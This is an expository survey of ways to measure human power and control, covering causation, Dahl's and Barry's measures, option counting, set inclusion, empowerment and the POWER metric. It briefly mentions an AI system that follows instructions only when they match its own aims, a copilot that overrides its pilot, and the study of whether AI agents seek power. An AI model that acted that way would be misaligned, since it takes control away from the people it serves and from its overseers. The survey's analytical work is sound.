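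One drawback of the repair is that its results depend on how someone models the situation. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) acknowledges that A may be a cause of B in one model but not in another. If a model of the noon deadline leaves out whether the AI system actually approved the loan, that fact can't be held fixed, and the officer's approval is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

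The number of combinations to check can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. Woydt and colleagues developed the first method that is certain to find every cause in a model without feedback loops. They showed it was practical for random networks of up to 15 yes-or-no variables, far fewer than a model of a government or an economy would need.

Causing an outcome is different from controlling it. The officer who approved the loan at ten caused the payment but could not have prevented it by refusing, since the AI system would have approved the loan at noon. If the question is whether people can still decide who gets a loan, Dahl's measure, M, is correctly zero for this application. A better way to deal with overdetermination is to average M over many applications. If the AI system would approve 90% of them, the officer's decision matters for the other 10%, and M averages 0.1.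 The Banzhaf index is similarly calculated over every combination of votes, whereas the Halpern-Pearl repair requires only one suitable set of circumstances.

### Luck and power

Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so M, his measure of power, is zero. Drivers also obey a police officer who makes them turn off their normal route, but the officer has power because they would not otherwise have turned.

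In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry divided success into luck, the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness, the amount that trying adds to that chance. The residents' association has a luck of 0.3 and a decisiveness of 0.5, so its chance of success is 0.8. In another town, the council would build a road with probability 0.90 without a campaign, and an association's campaign raises this to 0.95. That association is more likely to get its road, but its decisiveness is only 0.05.

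To separate luck from decisiveness, we need to know what happens when people don't try. *The Balance of Power and War*, a guide to research on conflict, says this is almost impossible to observe between countries. Most researchers in that field use an index based on each country's share of the world total for six quantities, such as military spending and steel production.

Dahl had a similar problem when studying the United States Senate. Voting records do not show what happens when a senator does nothing, so he compared bills a senator works for with bills the senator works against. The same method works for the residents' association. If the council builds the road with probability 0.8 when the association supports it, 0.3 when it does nothing and 0.2 when it opposes it, support adds 0.5 and opposition subtracts 0.1. The total effect is 0.6, which can be calculated as 0.8 − 0.2 without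 knowing the probability when the association does nothing.

The Senate records did not show what senators had done before each vote, so when Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators using votes from 1946 to 1954, they had to treat each senator's vote as a sign of what the senator had worked for. Dahl saw that this would give a top ranking to a "chameleon", a senator who had no influence but always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it. A senator who merely copied a powerful colleague would rank as high as that colleague.

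We can avoid this problem by varying what people want, independently of what was going to happen, and seeing whether the outcomes change to match. If a coin toss decided which side the chameleon had to support, the Senate would pass the same bills as before, and the chameleon would be on the winning side only half the time.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the two residents' associations wants a road. The first association gets its way 80% of the time whichever side it is on. The second gets its way 95% of the time when it wants a road. If its opposition would lower the chance of a road only from 0.90 to 0.85, it gets its way just 15% of the time when it doesn't want one, for an average of 55%. An association with no influence would average 50%. Doubling the averages and subtracting one, as Penrose did for voters, gives 0.6 for the first association and 0.1 for the second. Dahl's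 comparison of support and opposition gives the same figures.

If an AI system followed instructions only when they matched its own aims, people would discover that they lacked control only when they wanted something the system did not aim for. Similarly, a board of directors whose refusals would have no effect might not discover this until it refused something.

An association has one view about a road at a time, so the test depends on what would happen if it held a different one. A record of past campaigns can provide evidence about this but can't settle it. The test therefore measures an ability, which people can have without using, like the resident with a working panel who always sets the heating to 20 degrees.

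Measuring ability compares the outcomes of different wishes, so it does not require deciding what counts as doing nothing. However, someone still has to decide which wishes to consider and predict how people would act on them. Outcomes might also follow people's wishes without any action by them, for example if an AI system predicts what they want and provides it.

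## Counting the options people have

The simplest way to measure an ability is to count the outcomes a person could bring about. The resident with a working heating panel can bring about four temperatures, and the neighbour with the dead panel only one. Economists have studied this count mostly as a measure of freedom of choice. They use the term "opportunity set" for the things a person can choose, which is the same as an option set when every choice is certain to succeed. The options have to exclude one another, so each combination of heat and light is a single option. Control in bits is the logarithm of this count, so it always ranks people in the same order as the count does.

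### How three axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible assumptions, or axioms, leave no alternative to counting:

- **No choice:** all sets with only one option give equal freedom, whatever the option is.
- **Second option:** two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they compare.

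They also assume the ranking is transitive, which means that if A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C.

Suppose one person can get to work by train or bus, and another by car or bicycle. By the no-choice axiom, the train alone gives as much freedom as the car alone. By the independence axiom, adding the bus to both keeps them equal, so {train, bus} gives as much freedom as {car, bus}. The bus alone also gives as much freedom as the bicycle alone, so adding the car to both makes {car, bus} equal to {car, bicycle}. The two people therefore have equal freedom. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom.

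The comparison of sets of different sizes starts from the second-option axiom, which ranks {train, bus} above {train}. Adding the car to both sets preserves the ranking, so {train, bus, car} ranks above {train, car}. Since {train, car} offers the same freedom as every other pair, any three options offer more freedom than any two. The same steps show that four options offer more than three, and so on.

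Pattanaik and Xu called the result the "naive principle of simply counting" and did not recommend it. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) notes that they presented it as a kind of impossibility result. Anyone who finds counting too crude has to reject at least one of the axioms.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, worked out which axiom matters most by weakening the others. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the only new ranking is the trivial one that treats all sets as equal. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, a ranking can count options up to a limit, so an eleventh option might add nothing. Every ranking that survives is some form of counting, so Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result. He thinks counting makes sense if we know nothing that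 distinguishes one option from another, but we usually do know something.

### Options that nobody would want

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom. He thought it absurd to call a person who may only walk home and a person who may only hop home on one leg equally free just because each has one option. He also denied that every extra option adds freedom. Cote describes two of his examples. Someone with several interesting ways to live gains no freedom from the option of being beheaded at dawn, and a car buyer gains none from the offer of an identical car with a faulty gearbox.

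One reply is to rank each set by the person's favourite option in it. This requires only the person's own preferences, but it again confuses power with luck, because a neighbour who likes 20 degrees would score as high as the resident.

A less drastic reply counts an option only if some reasonable person might prefer it to the others available. Someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Jones and Sugden showed in 1982 that this approach conflicts with the no-choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} leaves it unchanged. Both additions produce the same set, {walk, hop}, so {walk} must give more freedom than {hop}.

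Rules of this kind can also produce circular rankings. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. They compare two sets by combining them and counting how many of the combined set's essential options each original set contains. Suppose everyone prefers a new car to any of three old cars, but people disagree about which old car is best, and some would rather take the train or cycle than drive.

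| Comparison | Essential options in each | More freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Three old cars or {train, bicycle} | 3 and 2 | Three old cars |
| {train, bicycle} or the new car | 2 and 1 | {train, bicycle} |
| The new car or three old cars | 1 and 0 | The new car |

Each set ranks above one of the others and below another, so no set gives the most freedom. Puppe and Xu take this as a sign that ranking sets requires more information about the options.

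Foster mentions that one could avoid the circle by giving each option a weight and adding up the weights. But the result then depends on who chooses the weights. A government that gave little weight to activities it disliked could ban them with hardly any fall in measured freedom. Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, defends keeping a pure count as one component of the ranking, because he thinks this best honours the liberal commitment to neutrality about values. The philosopher Ian Carter has a different objection to counting only valuable options. If options matter only because they are valuable, we can protect the valuable ones directly, and a measure of total freedom adds nothing.

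Sen's examples are also less of a problem for a measure of influence than for a measure of freedom. A person who can poison a town's reservoir has more influence over the town than a person who can't, even though no reasonable person would want to poison it.

### A red bus and a blue bus

Suppose a town has a train and a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. The number of ways to travel rises from two to three, but passengers can do hardly anything they couldn't do before. Cote gives a similar example from Carter's work, in which someone choosing among 21 brands of detergent doesn't seem much freer than someone choosing among seven.

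Near-duplicates are also a problem for theories that predict what people choose. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer trace the problem to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. A traveller offered any two of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train might be equally likely to take either. Offered all three, the same traveller may take the train more often than either bus. A model that gives each option a fixed weight can't reproduce both patterns.

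Duplicate options count against the independence axiom. Even if having only the train and having only the blue bus give equal freedom, adding a red bus seems to help the person with the train more than the person with the blue bus.

In later work, Pattanaik and Xu proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. This requires a judgement about what counts as similar. Suppose a thermostat has ten settings, one for each degree from 14 to 23. If temperatures within one degree of each other are similar, the smallest number of groups is five. If temperatures within three degrees are similar, the smallest number is three. The method also ignores how much dissimilar options differ. With a three-degree limit, it treats 14 and 18 as no more alike than 14 and 23, which are much further apart.

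A natural refinement is to say that a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the closest existing one. Martin van Hees proved that no transitive ranking can follow this rule if there are at least four possible options. The resident's four temperatures show why:

1. Start with {14, 17}. Adding 23 gives more freedom than adding 20, because 23 is six degrees from the nearest existing temperature and 20 is only three. So {14, 17, 23} beats {14, 17, 20}.
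2. Start with {14, 23}. Adding 17 or 20 gives the same freedom, because each is three degrees from the nearest temperature. So {14, 17, 23} equals {14, 20, 23}.
3. Start with {14, 20}. Adding 17 or 23 gives the same freedom, for the same reason. So {14, 17, 20} equals {14, 20, 23}.

The last two steps imply that {14, 17, 23} and {14, 17, 20} are equal, which contradicts the first step. Diversity can still be part of a measure, but this simple way of including it does not work.

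### Options that exist only on paper

A simple count counts each option fully or not at all. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that freedom also depends on how easy each possibility is to realise. Cote applies this to weakness of will. A heavy smoker who has resolved to quit and a person who has never smoked can both go a day without cigarettes, so a simple count gives them the same options, even though the smoker is much less likely to manage it.

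Cote's remedy is to record how accessible each option is. Foster suggests a similar measure, which gives each option a degree of availability between 0 and 1 and adds up the degrees. If a resident cannot read the panel's labels and presses at random, each of the four temperatures has a degree of ¼. The total is 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as having no choice, which seems right.

The sum is less convincing in other cases. Two options that each succeed half the time also add up to 1, even if the person can make either outcome more likely by trying for it. Foster's version would allow a formula that converts the chance of success into a degree of availability, but someone has to choose the formula and estimate how likely people are to succeed at things they may never have tried.

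### How the description changes the count

Suppose one town has eight pizzerias, all with the same menu of 40 Italian dishes. Another town has five restaurants, each with a different cuisine and 30 dishes of its own.

| What counts as an option | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | 8 | 5 |
| A cuisine | 1 | 5 |
| A dish at a particular restaurant | 320 | 150 |
| A dish, wherever it is served | 40 | 150 |

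Diners in the first town have more options under two of these descriptions and fewer under the other two. The ranking can change when a finer description splits some options more than others. If every option in both towns split into ten versions, both counts would rise tenfold and the ranking would stay the same.

Philosophers have tried to find a correct way to describe options in the nature of action. Hillel Steiner proposed measuring a person's freedom as the number of actions nobody prevents, divided by the total number of prevented and unprevented actions. This requires a way to count actions. When a driver puts an arm out of the window to signal a turn, some philosophers count two actions, and others count one action with two descriptions. People can describe anything they do in indefinitely many ways, so the two-action view threatens to make both numbers in Steiner's fraction infinite.

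Carter takes the one-action view and tries to count actions physically. He divides space and time into a grid of small cells and distinguishes actions by the cells they occupy. An action gets more weight if its foreseeable effects take up more space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first person's clap counts for more. Carter counts overlapping effects of different actions only once, to deal with near-duplicates such as the detergents.

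Cote argues that physical overlap is a poor guide to how similar activities are. Eating at one pizzeria is much like eating at another across town, but the two hardly overlap. Very different activities, such as watching a film, marking essays and playing chess, overlap almost completely when done on the same computer. The grid gives a definite count, but a person's influence over a town may have little to do with how much space the effects of that influence occupy.

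### Comparing without counting

A more cautious method, called the set-inclusion order, compares option sets directly. One position gives at least as much power as another if everything attainable from the second is also attainable from the first. This ranks {train, bus, car} above {train, bus} without requiring us to decide how much a car is worth or how similar it is to a bus.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) applies the idea to probability distributions over outcomes, so it also covers unreliable options. Suppose one flat has a reliable boiler and another has one that fails one hour in ten, leaving the flat at 14 degrees. The resident with the reliable boiler can reproduce anything the other can do. For example, choosing "high" nine times in ten at random and "off" otherwise gives a 90% chance of 23 degrees and a 10% chance of 14. The resident with the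 faulty boiler can't get 23 degrees for certain, so the reliable boiler gives strictly more power.

This comparison needs no weighting of goals because it holds for every goal. Whatever someone wants, the best option in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set lets them do at least as well. Conversely, if the second position offers an option that the first lacks, the second is better for some goal. As *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out, one set therefore contains another exactly when it lets people do at least as well whatever their goals are. The argument assumes that people choose from their own set. Foster notes that if a mortal enemy made the choice, extra options could only hurt.

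The order also provides a check on numerical measures. If a person can do everything from one position that they can do from another, and more, a measure of power should not give the first position a lower score. Counting options passes this test, but taking the average difference between them fails it. The average for {14, 23} is nine degrees. Adding 20 lowers it to six, even though the resident can still choose 14 or 23.

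Set inclusion leaves most real comparisons undecided. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the example of one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. The wealthy person could pay for a new library but can't walk along the beach, and the reverse is true of the poor person. Neither person's set of options contains the other's, so set inclusion does not rank them. They would remain unranked even if the wealthy person could do a million things that the poor person could not, as long as the poor person had one option the wealthy person lacked.

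Set inclusion can rank fewer pairs of people as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose two people each have an independent 50% chance of being able to bring about each of ten outcomes. One person's set of achievable outcomes contains the other's in about 11% of cases. With 20 outcomes, the figure is 0.6%. Real people's abilities are not independent, since money and health help with many things at once, but the world also has far more than 20 outcomes. Tarsney thinks real agents rarely if ever face options that set inclusion can rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Foster describes the choice as one between the "severe incompleteness" of inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting.

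Tarsney also considers a looser version, permuted inclusion, which lets us relabel the outcomes before checking whether one set contains the other. A person who can travel by train, bus or car then has more power than a person who can only cycle or walk, because relabelling "cycle" as "train" and "walk" as "bus" makes the second set part of the first. But when every option is certain to succeed, this is equivalent to counting the options, and it makes the same assumption that all outcomes are interchangeable.

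Strict inclusion is most useful for detecting losses with no compensating gain. When the automatic controller reduced the resident's choice from four temperatures to two and then to one, each new set was part of the previous one, so the resident lost power whichever temperatures matter. If the controller had also let the resident warm the flat by phone before coming home, strict inclusion would not show whether the resident had gained or lost power overall.

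## Empowerment: the information that actions carry to outcomes

Empowerment measures how much a resident's actions determine the temperature of their flat. It is 2 bits if the boiler is reliable and 1.63 bits if the boiler fails one hour in ten. Set inclusion shows that the resident with the reliable boiler has more power, but not how much more. Counting the temperatures each resident can reach gives four for both flats.

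### Information and channel capacity

These figures rest on information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

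Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the state before learning the action, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose the resident chooses each of the four settings equally often. With the reliable boiler, an observer who cannot see the panel has 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and looking at the panel removes all of it. With the faulty boiler, the observer starts with 1.98 bits and still has 0.35 bits after looking, so the mutual information is 1.63 bits.

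Mutual information depends on how often people choose each action. Communication engineers face the same difficulty, because the amount of information a telegraph line carries depends on what people send. The line itself has a limit, though, which engineers call its channel capacity. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce:

C = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions for A

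In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied this idea to agents. They treated actions as the messages an agent sends, the world as the line, and later states as the messages that arrive. They called the capacity of this line the agent's empowerment. Their 2008 paper *Keep Your Options Open* suggests that a drive towards empowerment could help an organism in many situations, because nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person.

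Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure potential influence, so they ignored the agent's actual behaviour and imagined its actions being chosen by an independent random source. If these random actions predict the later state, they must have affected it. Similarly, tossing a coin to decide which side the "chameleon" senator supports would show whether the senator's support affects the outcome.

### Reliable, unreliable and redundant actions

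| Situation | Information if all actions are equally likely | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions, each with a different certain outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two actions, each with its intended outcome 90% of the time and the opposite one otherwise | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In this case, measuring empowerment is equivalent to counting those outcomes.

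The second case is a pair of buttons that turn a lamp on and off but do the opposite one time in ten. If someone presses each button equally often, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Knowing which button the person pressed reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The buttons lose almost half their capacity because nobody knows which presses will fail. Capacity describes what is possible over many uses. With a suitable code, 1,000 presses could carry about 531 reliable yes-or-no messages. For someone who wants the lamp on just once, the 90% success rate is more informative.

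Buttons that did the opposite nine times in ten would also give 0.531 bits, since anyone who knew this could press the other button. Similarly, the father in Dahl's example, whose son always does the reverse of what he asks, could ask for the opposite of what he wants.

The third case, from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012), shows why the definition takes a maximum. Of the agent's 100 actions, 99 lead to the same outcome and one leads to a different outcome. If the agent chooses uniformly, the common outcome happens 99% of the time, and the mutual information is only 0.081 bits. Yet the agent can reliably choose between the two outcomes. If it takes the unusual action half the time and any of the other 99 the rest of the time, the mutual information is one bit. If empowerment were measured under uniform choice, adding 98 duplicates of one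 button to a working two-button panel would appear to remove most of the user's control.

Taking the maximum discounts duplicate options only if their outcomes count as the same. In the town with a train and a red bus, adding a blue bus leaves empowerment at 1 bit if the outcome is the type of transport, but raises it to 1.58 bits if the outcome includes the colour.

### Finding the best mix of actions

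For more complicated cases, researchers can use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate how much its outcomes differ from those of the current mix: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
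4. Repeat the last two steps until the mutual information stops rising noticeably.

In the case with 100 actions, the unusual outcome has a probability of 1% in the initial mix. The algorithm multiplies the unusual action's probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1, and raises the combined probability of the other actions from 0.99 to 1. Rescaling then gives the unusual action a probability of one half and the others a combined probability of one half, so one round is enough.

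The calculation usually takes more rounds when actions are unreliable. Suppose the panel in the flat with the faulty boiler has only "off" and "high". The probability of "high" falls from 50% to 46.4% after one round and settles at about 45.6%, which gives an empowerment of 0.763 bits. "High" ends up below 50% because it sometimes has the same outcome as "off".

### Looking further ahead

An agent often needs several steps to change anything important. The usual method treats each possible sequence of actions as a single action and records the final state. For example, a robot on a large floor of square tiles can move one tile north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put. It can reach 5 tiles in one step (2.3 bits), 61 in five steps (5.9 bits) and 221 in ten steps (7.8 bits).

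A longer horizon can also make new kinds of options available. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi. A waiting passenger raised the taxi's empowerment on squares up to two steps away, because the taxi could drive there and still have one step left to pick the passenger up. But empowerment doesn't always grow with the horizon. In another of their examples, with three states, the effective number of outcomes available from one state (2 to the power of its empowerment in bits) rises from 1.71 at one step to 2.17 at two, then falls to 2.02 by five.

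The original definition also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, which underrates agents whose influence comes from reacting. Suppose one of a building's ten lifts, chosen at random, breaks down each night, and the caretaker has time to visit only one. The outcome is a record of which lift broke and whether it works the next morning. If the caretaker must pick a lift before knowing which one broke, the choice can carry at most 0.47 bits of information to this record. A caretaker who knows which lift broke can decide whether it will work in the morning, and that choice can carry 1 bit.

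Ordinary mutual information can't measure this properly, because it also counts the lifts' influence on the caretaker. If the caretaker always repairs the broken lift, the visits and the record have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits in common, even though the result never varies. Researchers use directed information instead. At each step, it counts only how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, given all the earlier states:

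I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | earlier states), summed over the steps t

The directed information is zero for the caretaker who always repairs the broken lift, because anyone who knows which lift broke can already predict that it will work in the morning. If the caretaker tossed a coin to decide whether to repair it, the directed information would be 1 bit, the maximum.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment as the maximum directed information over all the ways an agent can react to what it sees. This is never lower than the version where actions are fixed in advance, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, but they were writing mainly about simple simulated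 agents. The difference could be large for people such as doctors, whose job is to respond to events.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment is calculated for the best possible way of choosing actions, which researchers may never observe. Effective empowerment is calculated from the choices the agent actually makes. If the resident chooses 20 degrees 70% of the time and each of the other temperatures 10% of the time, the settings carry 1.36 bits of information to the temperature instead of the maximum of 2. A resident who always chooses 20 degrees has an effective empowerment of zero.

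In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) define empowerment for a person working with an AI assistant. At each step, they take the mutual information between the person's current action and a state at a random later time, then add up these values, giving less weight to later steps. This definition is much easier to estimate because it requires only records of how the person and the assistant behave together.

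However, effective empowerment can change when people's abilities have not, as when it falls because the resident develops a firm preference for one temperature. It can also be high when people have little useful control. The resident who can't read the panel's labels and presses at random still has the full 2 bits under both this measure and the original one. Heitzig and Potham therefore criticise research on empowerment for leaving out people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals.

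Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. Because the guarantee is for an average over goals, it doesn't apply to the specific goal a person has.

### Assistants that do not know the user's goal

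An AI assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AvE*. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and only the assistant could move the blocks. The researchers compared an assistant that increased empowerment with others that tried to infer the person's goal.

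| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that failed sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where the goal was. Increasing empowerment was slower but avoided this problem.

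Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot that was not given the landing site's location. People landed successfully 17% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded only landing, and 33% when it also rewarded an approximation of empowerment. But when the researchers gave this second reward too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and keep the craft hovering, because landing reduces the pilot's options even when the pilot's only goal is to land.

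The experiment approximated empowerment by the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights, because calculating true empowerment would have taken too long. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If all settings are equally likely, a panel that offers only 14 and 23 degrees has a variance of 20.25. Adding settings of 17 and 20 degrees lowers the variance to 11.25 but doubles the empowerment in bits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a stabilising copilot helped, but weaker evidence for empowerment itself.

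Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase effective empowerment in larger simulations. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their assistant scored between 21% and 40% higher than one that acted at random, depending on the kitchen. The assistant from 2020 did worse than random in all three kitchens. Myers and colleagues tested their assistants only with simulated players, not real people. They also warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with what people want. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

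Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to a coding assistant based on a language model. They reasoned that programmers have little empowerment while typing code that an observer could predict, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. The method finds the stopping point by using a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of text, then multiplying these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the next three pieces have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, the products are 90%, 72% and 43%, so the assistant should write two pieces and stop.

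In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer. This suggests that leaving decisions to people can make an assistant more useful. However, the method measures how predictable the code is, and the study did not test how much control the programmers had over the finished program. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead estimates effective empowerment from text as a sign of how capable the AI agents themselves are.

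### Several agents at once

One person's empowerment can depend on what other people do. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If the neighbour upstairs never touches their switch, the person downstairs has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If the neighbour flips it one time in ten without warning, this falls to 0.531 bits. If the neighbour flips it half the time, it falls to zero, even though the two switches together determine whether the lamp is on.

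Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use the same principle and treat other agents' actions as noise. They simulated two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic cord, each controlled to maximise its own empowerment over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually swung upright and held the weaker one down. Pendulums of similar strength could both reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. When the researchers made one pendulum maximise the other's empowerment instead, the assisted pendulum could get upright even with a motor too weak to do so alone.

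They also simulated a flock of 125 agents. In a standard model of flocking, the agents gradually turn to face the same way and lose control over their individual directions. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The split depended partly on the researchers' choice to measure each agent's control over its own heading and not its influence on where the whole flock went.

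The choice of whose empowerment to increase matters for assistants too. Yang and colleagues showed that helping one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment.

### What empowerment leaves out

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to count only the influence that an agent can detect with its own sensors. If a factory owner's pollution kills fish downstream and the owner never finds out, those deaths don't count toward the owner's empowerment. Better sensors can also raise empowerment without giving the agent any new power over the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to gain control over what one observes: reaching more states of the world, or sensing finer differences between them. For human influence, it seems better to measure effects on the world directly, but someone then has to choose which effects to include.

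Empowerment also depends on how precisely we choose to measure outcomes. Suppose a perfectly reliable dial can set any temperature from 14 to 23 degrees. A thermometer that shows half degrees has 19 possible readings, which gives 4.2 bits of empowerment. One that shows tenths of a degree has 91, which gives 6.5 bits. With unlimited precision and no noise, empowerment could be infinite. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, therefore recommend stating the precision and keeping it the same in every comparison.

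Empowerment is also hard to calculate. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. A person who chooses among ten options once a day has 10³⁰ possible sequences in a 30-day month. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt judged that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needed too much computation to control robots in real time, and they proposed a faster approximation. For large systems, Takahashi and Hayashi suggest reporting a lower bound. This makes a loss of influence hard to detect, because the bound could fall either when people have less control or when the estimate becomes less accurate.

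Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally important, even when it is calculated perfectly. A president who can choose between war and peace has 1 bit of empowerment over that outcome, the same as someone who can turn a light on or off. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give a person control over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have.

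Empowerment can also stay the same when someone gains an option that matters a great deal to them. Suppose a traveller can ask for any of three towns, A, B and C. The traveller reaches the chosen town 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, which gives 0.663 bits. A new bus starts running that goes to A or B with equal probability and never to C. Someone who would be in danger in C can now avoid it, whereas before the risk of ending up there was at least 10%. Yet empowerment stays at 0.663 bits, because taking the bus would not make the traveller's choices carry any more information about where they end up.

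## POWER: the average ability to pursue many goals

One way to capture the benefit of the bus that never goes to C is to average how well the traveller could do across many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a measure called POWER. They needed a definition of power to study whether AI agents would seek it under most goals. The same definition can also describe what people could achieve.

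### The formula

A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. For example, a resident who wants the flat at 20 degrees might give 1 to that temperature and 0 to all others. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from that state.

Suppose the flat is at 14 degrees, the panel works, and γ is 0.9. The resident gets no reward now but can have 20 degrees at every later step, so the optimal value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The optimal value is 0 for a neighbour whose flat is stuck at 14 degrees.

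POWER averages this over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- **E** is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.
- **V\*(s, γ)** is the best the agent could do from state s with reward function R.
- **R(s)** is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
- **(1 − γ)/γ** turns a total into an average per step. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Without this correction, POWER could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

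### Three positions compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small abstract model, whose states we can think of as towns. Each town's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. One person can never leave their town. A second can move between two towns and stay in either. A third can stay at home or visit another town, but must return home after one step.

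The first person gets an average reward of 1/2, whatever γ is. The second can settle in the better of two towns, whose reward averages 2/3 because two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three parts of equal average length.

The third person can choose the better town for the first step, which gives 2/3 on average. At the second step they are at home whether they travelled or not, which gives 1/2. The pattern then repeats, so their POWER is:

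(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| Position | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Stuck in one town | 0.500 |
| Can only visit the second town | 0.588 |
| Can live in either town | 0.667 |

### Zero control is not zero POWER

The person who can never leave has no control over anything but scores 0.5, the average reward. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that when rewards are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the lowest possible POWER is the average reward, and only a state with no choice has it.

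Percentages of POWER are misleading because someone with no control still scores above zero. With uniform rewards, someone who can choose freely among k lasting outcomes has a POWER of k/(k + 1), so the resident with four temperatures scores 0.8. After the automatic controller takes over completely, the resident has no control but still scores 0.5, which is 62.5% of their original POWER.

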